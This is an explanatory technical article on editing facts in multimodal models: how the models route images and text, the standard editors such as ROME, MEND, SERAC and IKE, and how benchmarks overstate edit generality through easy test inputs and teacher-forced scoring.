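# Why edits to multimodal models overfit to the image or wording they were made with

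## What is a multimodal model, and what does it mean to edit one?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Most such models answer in text, and some also generate images. To say who wrote a book shown in a photograph, the model has to recognise the book and recall its author, and it learns to do both by training on large collections of pictures and text. Model editing means changing one piece of what the model has learned, such as the author of a book, without retraining it. These edits often overfit. The model gives the new answer for the photograph or sentence used in the edit, but gives the old one when the same book appears in another photograph or when a question names the book without showing it.

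Developers edit models because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained in 2019, which might still give Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson when asked for the British prime minister. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, policy and privacy requirements as further reasons to revise a model already in use. Editing is also faster than retraining. On GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports about four seconds per edit for ROME, which rewrites a single weight matrix, and 98 seconds for 10,000 edits with MEND, an editor that must itself be trained first.

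### From photograph to answer

*Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a photograph of John Fowles's novel *The French Lieutenant's Woman* with the question "Who is the author of the book in the image?" This example is enough to distinguish most of the things people mean by editing a multimodal model.

The photograph first goes to the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of vectors, v = [v₁, …, vₙ]. These vectors describe the picture's contents in a format that a language model cannot use, so a second module, the projector, maps them into the space where the language model represents words, giving h = Proj(v). The language model, called the language backbone, then receives the projected image vectors and the vectors for the question's words as one sequence, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of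 a word) at a time.

Multimodal models differ mainly in the part that connects the image encoder to the language model. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, this is a small projector of one or two layers. BLIP-2 uses a Q-Former, a compact transformer that condenses the image before passing it on. The two models were also trained differently. According to *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), BLIP-2 learned contrastively, by matching pictures with their captions, while LLaVA learned by following instructions about pictures.

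The question doesn't name the book, so the model has to get from the image to the book and then from the book to its author. Fang and colleagues write this chain as I → S → O, for image, subject and object. An edit can change either link, or it can bypass the subject and connect the image directly to a new answer.

### The feed-forward layer as a store of facts

The language backbone is a stack of layers. Each token in the sequence has a vector, its hidden state, and every layer adds two contributions to that vector. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, write the step for a multimodal model as

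hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where hˡ is the hidden state after layer l. The term aˡ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and mˡ is the output of the feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Leaving out some constants, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, give the feed-forward layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

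Here x is the input vector, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a simple function that typically sets negative numbers to zero. The layer compares x with each row of K to get a number that is large if x resembles the row and zero if it doesn't. It then multiplies each row of V by the number from the corresponding row of K and adds up the results. This works like a look-up table, except that several entries can match at once. The rows of K are the keys, which detect patterns, and the rows of V are the values, which hold what the layer returns when it detects those patterns.

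Geva and colleagues checked whether the keys correspond to patterns a person would recognise. They drew 160 keys from a 16-layer language model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the fragments often shared only a last word, while in the upper layers they shared a subject, such as television shows. A typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 keys in a layer, so the output is nearly always a blend. This complicates editing because a row that contributes to one answer also contributes to others.

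*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that these layers hold facts in particular. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a language model, on 1,000 factual prompts in three ways. They first ran each prompt normally, then added noise to the name of the subject, which made the right answer less likely. In the third run they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its value from the normal run, to measure how much of the answer that state could recover. Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect. Restoring the feed-forward output there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

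For this reason, most editors that change weights target the feed-forward layers. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the look-up table as one interpretation of what the layer does. Both experiments used models that read only text, so they don't show whether a photograph of a book reaches the same entries as its title.

### Three kinds of edit and their scope

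Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*The French Lieutenant's Woman*, author, John Fowles). An edit replaces the object. For example, Fang and colleagues replace John Fowles with William Gibson. The new fact is deliberately false. An unedited model has no reason to answer "William Gibson", so if a model gives that answer after the edit, the edit is the likely cause.

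*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for multimodal editing, splits what a model knows about a picture into two parts. The visual part, (i, e), means that image i shows entity e, and the textual part, (s, r, o), is the ordinary triple. When the entity in the picture is the subject of the triple, the two parts combine into (i, r, o), for example (this image, author, John Fowles). An edit can target the visual part, the textual part or the combination, and these targets differ in scope.

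*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. An input's resemblance to the one used to make the edit is a poor guide to whether it is in scope. If an edit changes the model's answer for the British prime minister to Boris Johnson, then "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is in scope, although its wording and answer are both different. But an edit about one naval vessel's type does not extend to an almost identical question about another vessel.

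Suppose the edit changes the book's author to William Gibson. The model should then name Gibson whether the book is identified by its title, this photograph, or a photograph of another copy, and however the question is worded. Answers that depend on who the author is, such as the author's nationality, should change to match. The edit should not affect the model's answers about who wrote other books or about this book's other properties, and the model should still identify the book in the photograph as *The French Lieutenant's Woman*.

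An edit to what the picture shows has a quite different scope. Suppose an edit makes the model identify the photograph as Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asked for the author of the book in the image, the model should now answer Harper Lee, because what it knows about that novel now applies to the image. The edit changes no facts about either novel, so a text-only question about who wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman* should still get the answer John Fowles. Benchmarks also include other photographs of the same book in the scope. *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests each edit on a second picture of the same thing from a different perspective or with a different appearance. Photographs of other books should be identified as before. In practice this kind of edit corrects a misrecognition, and Wu and colleagues describe it as the usual target of multimodal editing, whereas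 editing in text-only models usually changes relations between things.

The remaining case is a correction to the answer about this one picture. The edit consists of the photograph, the question about the author and the new answer, William Gibson, with no reason for the change. It should hold for rewordings of the question and for other photographs of the book, and it should not affect answers about the colour of the cover or about pictures of other things. Beyond that, its scope is ambiguous. If the novel has a new author, the answer to the text question should change as well. If the picture shows some book by Gibson, the text question should keep its old answer, and the edit doesn't determine which book it is. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by adding information that marks the edit as a change to the fact, and they then require the text answer to change too.

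The distinction matters because an edit can correct a model's answer by making the wrong change. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model mistakes a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi for Alexis Mac Allister, so it answers that the man pictured plays for Liverpool. An edit could correct this answer by storing the falsehood that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The edit would pass a test that checked only that answer.

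### The standard editors

Five editors recur in research on multimodal editing, and all of them began as methods for text-only language models. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts editors by whether they write new knowledge into the model's weights or supply it from outside. Fine-tuning, MEND and ROME change the weights, SERAC keeps an external memory, and IKE changes the prompt.

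Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the corrected example alone. It moves each weight along the gradient, the direction that makes the new answer more probable. Huang and colleagues fine-tune either layers of the language backbone or the vision side of the model. According to Mitchell and colleagues, fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, even under a constraint that keeps the weights close to their old values.

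MEND starts from the same gradient but passes it through small auxiliary networks, which turn it into a more targeted weight change. These networks are trained beforehand on many sample edits, with an objective that rewards the new answer on related inputs, such as rewordings, and penalises any change in the model's output on unrelated ones. The computation is manageable because the gradient of a weight matrix for one token is the product of two vectors, so the networks can process those vectors instead of the whole matrix.

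ROME treats one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model as the look-up table described earlier. It computes a key k\* from the subject's name, averaged over several contexts, and searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new object. It then sets the layer's second weight matrix to Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and what the matrix returned for k\* before, and C summarises the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text. This update makes k\* retrieve v\* exactly while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. In its original form, ROME computes the key from a name in text and uses no images.

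SERAC stores each edit in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each new input, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that a stored edit applies to it. If the probability is 0.5 or higher, a second network, called the counterfactual model, answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts the new fact into the prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes it as text placed before the question that makes the model give the new object instead of the old one. The text contains the fact and demonstrations chosen for their similarity to it, and the edit lasts only while the text stays in the prompt.

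### How researchers score an edit

Suppose an editor has changed a model to name William Gibson as the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, using one photograph of the book and the question "Who is the author of the book in the image?" Six measures cover the ways this edit can succeed or fail.

| Measure | What it tests | Test question | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The exact input used for the edit | Same photograph: "Who is the author of the book in the image?" | William Gibson |
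| Text generality | A rewording | Same photograph: "Who wrote the book shown here?" | William Gibson |
| Image generality | Another picture of the same thing | New photograph of the novel, original question | William Gibson |
| Locality | An input outside the edit's scope | Same photograph: "What colour is the cover?" | Whatever the model answered before |
| Stability | The same question about a different thing | Photograph of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, original question | Harper Lee |
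| Portability | A further step of reasoning | Same photograph: "Which country does the author come from?" | Gibson's country |

Each score is the share of test cases that succeed. Here f(i, x; θ) is the model's answer to image i and question x with weights θ, and θ′ denotes the weights after the edit. Reliability is the share of edits for which f(i, x; θ′) equals the new answer. Text generality replaces x with a rewording, and image generality replaces i with another picture. Locality is the share of inputs for which the answer doesn't change, so f(i, x; θ′) = f(i, x; θ). An unchanged wrong answer therefore counts as a success, because locality measures consistency rather than correctness, as *ComprehendEdit* (2024) notes.

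Locality scores also depend heavily on how closely the test inputs resemble the edit. One locality question in Fang and colleagues' benchmark, "What sort of vehicle uses this item?", has nothing to do with books or authors. Huang and colleagues set a much harder test by choosing pictures that resemble the edited one and asking similar questions about them, so locality scores from different benchmarks are difficult to compare. Fang and colleagues suspected that wholly unrelated questions make the task too easy, and introduced stability for that reason. A model that has learned to answer "William Gibson" whenever someone asks for an author will pass a question about vehicles but fail one about *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

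The rules for counting an answer as correct also vary. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2023), which introduced an early benchmark for the field, distinguishes exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, from accuracy, which is the proportion of correct tokens. "William Golding" would earn partial credit under accuracy.

Authors also don't all use these names in the same way. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes under generality any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, which the multimodal benchmarks usually test separately as portability. Fang and colleagues use "reliability" even when the edit used only the book's title and the test shows a photograph of the book. Success in that case is better called cross-modal transfer, because the edit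 must work on a form of input that the editor never received.

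## Do a picture and a name lead to the same knowledge inside the model?

Suppose someone edits a model to give a different author for *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, using only the book's title. Whether the model also gives the new author for a photograph of the book depends on how it processed the two inputs before the edit. If the photograph and the title lead to a shared internal representation of the novel, one edit can change the answer for both. If the model retrieves the author through different components for each input (separate pathways), the edit may change the answer for only one. Researchers have found evidence of both shared representations and separate pathways, sometimes in the same model.

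### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

Many multimodal models, including LLaVA, take their vision encoder from CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a single vector of length 1.

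The training is contrastive, which means that CLIP receives a batch of N pictures and their N captions and learns which caption belongs to which picture. Write xᵢ for the vector of picture i and yⱼ for the vector of caption j. Their similarity xᵢ · yⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss for matching pictures to captions is

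L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

A second term matches captions to pictures in the same way, and CLIP minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, and training lowered it to 0.01.

The loss depends only on how far the right caption outscores the wrong ones. A picture might have a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with another. Both values are low, since a cosine of 0.3 means an angle of about 73 degrees. But at a temperature of 0.01, the right caption contributes e³⁰ to the sum and the wrong one e¹⁰, so the right caption's term is larger by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Even if every wrong caption in one of Radford and colleagues' batches of 32,768 pairs scored 0.1, the loss for this picture would be only about 0.00007, and turning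 the picture's vector towards its caption's would barely reduce it. At a temperature of 1, the factor would be e⁰·², about 1.2, and the loss would stay high.

### Why image and text vectors stay apart

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs and found that images and captions occupied completely separate regions. The average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. They called this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a form of input such as image or text.

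Liang and colleagues attributed the gap between image and text vectors to both the starting weights and the loss. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. To separate the two causes, they trained one CLIP model normally and another after rotating its text vectors onto its image vectors. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the normal model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated one, so training creates a gap even when the vectors start close together, but the gap is larger when they start apart.

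Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) explain why in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, using an experiment without text. They gave two encoders the same design and starting weights, then trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' average vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier correctly identified which encoder had produced each vector every time. At a temperature of 0.09, the average vectors were only 0.07 apart.

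Mager and colleagues trace this to pairs that the encoders cannot rank correctly. When a wrong match outscores the right one and the temperature τ is low, the loss is roughly the difference in their scores divided by τ, so a shortfall of 0.05 gives a loss of about 5 when τ is 0.01. The encoders can reduce this loss by giving all candidates about the same score, without learning which match is right. This packs the candidates into a tight cluster some distance from the picture.

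In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) analyse encoders whose embeddings start apart, as CLIP's do. They prove that under certain conditions training first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap, after which the loss has no gradient in that direction. Every picture's embedding then differs from its caption's by the same vector. Other explanations remain possible, including insufficient training and biased training data, which *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists. But the experiment on digits supports the claim in *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) that contrastive training can produce the gap without any difference between images and text.

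The constant offset matters for editing because it makes a modality gap compatible with a shared representation. If every book's photograph lies in the same direction and at the same distance from its title, the relations between books are the same in both regions, and a later layer could cancel the offset and treat photograph and title alike.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how well a model connects pictures with words. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 0.7, the gap almost vanished, but the share of pictures for which CLIP ranked the right caption first fell from 75.8 to 49.7 per cent. When they instead included some image–image and text–text pairs among the wrong matches, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12 and the share stayed at 75.8 per cent. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) also concludes that the gap does not affect all tasks in the same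 way.

Image and text vectors are also separated in models other than CLIP. *CAFe* (2025) reports a significant gap between them in LLaVA-OV, even though the same model produced both. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compares the projector's output with the language backbone's word vectors in three LLaVA models and reports average absolute cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.08. A photograph therefore enters the backbone as vectors that don't resemble those of any word, and any shared representation has to form in later layers.

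### Evidence for a shared representation

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to one concept in several forms. One of these multimodal neurons responded to photographs of spiders, the comic-book character Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Because the encoder received the word as a picture of letters, the finding shows that CLIP connects different kinds of image, but not that a photograph and typed text activate the same neuron.

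Evidence from language backbones is more directly relevant to editing. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that the hidden states for a picture of a cat gradually move towards the vector for the word "cat". *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result by presenting the same content to three models as an image and as text, and measuring how similar the hidden states are at each layer. The similarity rose with depth in all three models, slowly in most cases, though in Gemma-3-12B it was high through most of the model.

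To test whether this alignment affects answers, they copied the hidden states of image tokens from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Accuracy on image questions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. This figure is somewhat inflated because they searched many combinations of layers and reported the best. On questions about facts, the gains were only 0.3 to 2.4 points, and in two of the three models, applying the same procedure to text helped more in over half of the settings. The alignment is real, but these results make it doubtful that it helps models recall facts.

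Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, dispute that image representations develop much. In a small study, mainly of PaliGemma-3B, they replaced the image tokens' hidden states in the last three layers with copies from layers 2 to 4. The model's output barely changed. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) was 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to text tokens. Much of this gap may come from the experiment's design. The text tokens include the one from which the model produces its answer, so overwriting them is certain to disrupt the output, whereas image tokens in the last three layers have little chance left to affect it.

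### Evidence for separate pathways

A model may use different components to process a picture and a name even if the resulting hidden states are similar. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by looking for circuits, which are minimal sets of components (here attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons) that are enough to perform a task. They required each circuit to reproduce at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the strength of preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

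The researchers used matched image and text versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, the mood of a scene, and facts about people and landmarks. For example, the model had to name Dennis Rodman's sport from either his photograph or his name. On average, the circuits for the two versions shared only 18 per cent of their components. The overlap was almost zero where the models processed the picture or its text equivalent, 12 per cent over the words of the question, and 38 per cent at the token where the answer appears.

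They then swapped parts of the circuits between the picture and text versions. The parts that process the question and produce the answer worked almost equally well in either version, so these parts perform much the same function even though their components differ. When they swapped the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent, performance fell to the level of randomly chosen components.

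Even if two sets of components perform the same function, editing the weights of one leaves the other unchanged. Over the question and the answer, Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron at two different positions as two components, but an edit to that neuron's weights acts at every position, so their overlap figures may understate how much of an edit would affect both kinds of input. For the picture and the name themselves, they ignored position and still found almost no overlap. An editor such as ROME takes its key from this part of the input. Fu and colleagues also found hardly any overlap in InstructBLIP between the neurons most active for a name and those most active for an image.

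### Why models recall facts less well from a photograph

Venhoff and colleagues use the term "two-hop problem" for the task of identifying what a photograph shows and then recalling a fact about it. To test whether models fail at recall even when they identify the subject, they took pictures from Wikipedia, had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each, and discarded every picture that the model under test could not identify. They then asked each of 14 models 1,000 questions, once with the photograph and once with the name. Eleven did worse with the photograph. The table shows results for five of the models, including results when the models were prompted to describe what they knew before answering.

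| Model | Name | Photograph | Name, reasoning first | Photograph, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Reasoning before answering helped most models more with photographs than with names. This fits the idea that once a model has written down the name, it can recall the fact as it would from text. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit, and Venhoff and colleagues note that reasoning often made its responses less structured.

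To locate the problem, researchers added noise to the name or the image and estimated how much each layer contributed to the original answer. With names, the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the prompt's last token mattered in every language model they tested. With photographs, only the second of these locations mattered in the three LLaVA models they examined, but both mattered in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The result for those two models is some of the best evidence for a shared pathway.

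They also trained a simple classifier, or probe, at each layer to identify, from the hidden states, which of 50 things a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers, and their accuracy rose sharply only in the middle-to-late layers. By then the computation has passed the early layers, where the backbone recalls facts from a name. The "early layers" finding in this work is about recalling facts, so it is not evidence that LLaVA recognises things early. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes could identify the thing at every layer.

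The probes read the tokens of the question, so they would miss an identity present only in the image tokens. For a more direct test, Venhoff and colleagues used questions that the backbone answered correctly from the name but LLaVA answered wrongly from the photograph. They copied the backbone's feed-forward outputs for the name into LLaVA's early layers, which recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. Copying them to random positions recovered 16 per cent. The missing early step therefore accounts for only part of the loss.

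Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) appear to contradict this in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They adapted causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL and which involves corrupting an input and then restoring internal states. In LLaVA-7B, restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 4 strongly affected the answer, while in a text-only model with the same backbone the important layers were 4 to 7. They concluded that multimodal models retrieve information from earlier layers than language models do.

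However, Basu and colleagues corrupted the question and left the image intact, because noise on the hundreds of image tokens made the original answer hard to recover. For a picture of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer referred to the picture. Restoring the early hidden states for "this building" may only redirect the model to the picture, and it could then identify the building in a later layer. Basu and colleagues did find that attention carries some image information to the question in the first layer. That information need not yet identify the building, and the probes suggest that in LLaVA it doesn't.

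### Two meanings of "entangled"

"Entanglement" can mean the coupling of image and text in a shared representation, or feature entanglement, in which different facts have such similar hidden states that changing one disturbs the other. These two properties affect an edit differently, and we can state the difference precisely using ROME's update.

For an input with key k, the update changes the layer's output by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), where k\* is the key for the edited subject. Dividing by the change at k\* gives the share of the edit that this input receives:

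s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

An s of 1 means the full change and 0 means none. Suppose an edit uses the title of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* to change the book's author. If image and text are coupled at this layer, a photograph of the book produces a key with s close to 1, and the model gives the new author for both the title and the photograph. If the pathways are separate, s is close to 0 and the model still gives the old author for the photograph.

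Feature entanglement concerns the keys of other books. If the key for *To Kill a Mockingbird* has an s of 0.5, questions about that novel receive half of a change that should not affect them. Feature entanglement therefore damages locality and stability, whereas coupling improves cross-modal transfer. An edit can fail to reach a photograph of the right book and still corrupt the answer for a different one.

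How well an edit transfers also depends on which layer is edited. In the LLaVA models, the identity of a pictured thing becomes readable only in the middle-to-late layers, so editing an early layer using the title would probably not carry over to the photograph, even if the two representations match in later layers. The same edit should transfer better in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which use the early layers for both kinds of input.

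Coupling is not always an advantage, because some edits should change only what the model recognizes in a picture. Wu and colleagues argue that models link images to things, and things to facts, at different points in the computation. If an editor changes a layer after the representations of a photograph of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* and the book's title have merged, the model may also answer text-only questions about the book incorrectly. A change before that point would not affect those answers, but it would have to work for every other photograph of the book without help from the shared representation.

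## Does an edit hold for other images and other wordings of the same thing?

An edit made with one photograph and one question can be tested with a new photograph of the same thing or a rewording of the question. On the first two benchmarks for multimodal editing, most editing methods passed such tests more than 95 per cent of the time. Easy test inputs and lenient scoring raised these scores considerably, so they understate how much edits overfit. Many of the same edits also changed the model's answers about pictures of other things.

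### The first two benchmarks

*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* introduced the benchmark MMEdit in 2023. Its edits correct mistakes that models made when answering questions about pictures or writing captions. In one case, the model calls a barrier a ladder and the edit supplies the right word. The researchers tested text generality by having the language model ChatGLM reword the questions. They tested image generality by giving a caption of the original picture to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and using its output as the new picture.

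On BLIP-2, MEND produced exactly the right answer for 98.5 per cent of the original questions and 97.5 per cent of the rewordings. SERAC scored 99.9 per cent on both, while IKE fell from 99.7 to 91.6 per cent. The researchers found that edits carried over to new images less well than to new wordings. But when Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran MMEdit on BLIP-2 for *BalancEdit*, fine-tuning, IKE and MEND all scored between 96 and 100 per cent on the new images.

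VLKEB followed in 2024 with real photographs. Its edits change how a model identifies what a picture shows, for example from the city of Wichita Falls to Fort Smith. Huang and colleagues used CLIP to find similar pairs among the photographs of each thing, then checked the pairs by hand. They tested six editors on five models, counting fine-tuning of the language backbone and of the vision side as separate editors. Image generality was above 95 per cent in 25 of the 30 combinations, and text generality was above 95 per cent in 27.

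### Why the test inputs are easy

Many rewordings barely change the question. In an example from *ComprehendEdit*, "What color is the floor?" becomes "What color is the ground?" *ComprehendEdit* also introduces an editor that adds worked examples to the prompt. This editor scored 90.2 per cent on rewordings when it could draw on only 1 per cent of the training examples, and 90.6 per cent when it could draw on 20 per cent. The researchers attribute this to how simple the rewordings are.

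Generated images have a different problem, because the caption may leave out the detail the question is about. If a caption mentions a man on a bench but not the colour of the floor, Stable Diffusion may choose another colour, and the edited answer to a question about the floor may be wrong for the new picture. A model that gives that answer anyway still scores a success, even though it has ignored the picture. *ComprehendEdit* does not measure image generality at all because of such changes in content. VLKEB avoids the problem by using real photographs, but choosing pairs that CLIP rates as similar favours pictures that a vision encoder already represents in much the same way.

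Both benchmarks also keep the question the same when they change the picture, so SERAC passes the image test almost automatically. In VLKEB, SERAC's scope classifier is based on BERT, a text-only language model, so it can match a new input to a stored edit by the question alone. When Huang and colleagues made a series of edits on BLIP-2 and tested each one immediately, SERAC scored about 90 per cent on the original input, on rewordings and on new images. When they tested each edit after ten more, the score for rewordings was 41 per cent, but the score for new images was still 90 per cent. The exact question was still in memory, whereas a rewording often retrieved the wrong edit.

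With SERAC, the same question about a picture of something else also retrieves the edit. Its image locality on VLKEB was below 5 per cent on all five models, so its near-perfect image generality is little evidence that the edited model recognises the thing in the new photograph. MEND's image generality was also high, at 94 to 99.5 per cent, but it left 79 to 93 per cent of answers about similar pictures unchanged. This is the strongest evidence in VLKEB that an edit's effect can depend on what the picture shows and not just on the question.

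### How scoring raises the numbers

These scores are often token accuracies. MMEdit also reports exact matches, and the two can differ widely. After the last layer of MiniGPT-4's language backbone was fine-tuned, 70.1 per cent of tokens on the edited inputs were right, but only 0.1 per cent of whole answers were.

Teacher forcing can raise token accuracy further. The evaluator gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer when it predicts each new one, whereas in normal use the model reads the tokens it has written itself. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes teacher forcing as a single pass over the question and the correct answer that predicts every answer token at once.

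Suppose the target is "William Gibson" and each word is one token. A model that would still answer "John Fowles" predicts "John" first, which is wrong. The evaluator then supplies "William", and the model may well predict "Gibson" next, in which case the failed edit scores 50 per cent.

The metric definitions in MMEdit, VLKEB and *ComprehendEdit* don't specify whether the model writes freely, but two of them show signs of teacher forcing. Huang and colleagues remark that an unedited model can get part of an answer right "through a forward pass". In one *ComprehendEdit* example, an edited MiniGPT-4 calls a gorilla a "monilla". A model writing freely would be unlikely to produce this word. Under teacher forcing, it could predict "mon", perhaps the start of "monkey", then receive "gor" from the evaluator and complete it with "illa".

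Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring affects results for text-only editors. They applied six editors to three language models, using questions that the unedited models had answered wrongly. Average reliability was 96 per cent under the usual scoring and 39 per cent under conditions closer to real use. To separate the causes, they changed one condition at a time on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. The table shows reliability for three editors, including WISE, which stores edits in an added memory. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

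| Scoring condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of correct tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Prompt also contains a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Model writes freely, up to the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

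Removing the correct earlier tokens lowered these editors' scores by 8 to 25 percentage points. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered them more, by 22 to 37 points, because edited models often gave the new answer and then repeated it or added something false. Teacher forcing hides this problem too, since it fixes the length of the answer. The fall from 96 to 39 per cent therefore has several causes, and the loss of the correct earlier tokens is not the largest.

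Stricter scoring lowers the results for both original and reworded questions, so it does not necessarily reveal more overfitting. On the same questions, text generality fell from 78 to 35 per cent, and the gap between original and reworded questions shrank from 18 points to 4. On COUNTERFACT, an older text benchmark, the gap under strict scoring was 27 points. The usual scoring overstates how often edits work, but how much they depend on wording varies with the test questions.

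These experiments did not include images or editors that work through the prompt, such as IKE, so the drop may be a different size in multimodal models. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports a small example of the same problem, although the edit changed a skill rather than a fact. The edit improved a vision-language model's reading of Arabic handwriting under teacher forcing but lowered its score by 0.012 when it wrote freely. In text-only research, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free writing as a core measure because teacher forcing overestimates what a model can do.

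### New photographs in MMKE-Bench

In *MMKE-Bench*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used knowledge that is harder to edit. Their edits use free-form descriptions instead of triples and cover three kinds of knowledge. Visual entities are people and things, and an edit might give a footballer a false nationality and club. Visual semantics are what the things in a picture mean, such as a referee's gesture for offside. User-specific knowledge is new information about one person, such as who owns a particular toy. To test image generality, they asked the same question about another available photograph, picked at random. They did not test rewordings.

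The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 with two editors. Each figure is the share of tokens that were correct. Du and colleagues also don't say whether they used teacher forcing.

| Knowledge | Editor | Edited image | Another image | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entities | Fine-tuning (backbone) | 49.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Visual entities | IKE | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| Visual semantics | Fine-tuning (backbone) | 48.3% | 47.5% | 14.5% |
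| Visual semantics | IKE | 61.9% | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| User-specific | Fine-tuning (backbone) | 47.8% | 48.6% | 13.1% |
| User-specific | IKE | 62.7% | 62.8% | 22.9% |

Changing the photograph made almost no difference to the scores. Du and colleagues conclude that edits generalise well across images, because the models extract the features that different pictures of a thing have in common. But the edits often failed on the original photograph too, and part of each score does not come from the edit. Fine-tuning only the projector cannot affect questions without an image, yet after this kind of edit LLaVA-1.5 matched 35.7 per cent of the target tokens on text questions about edited entities. The unedited model must get the same score, even though the target answers are false.

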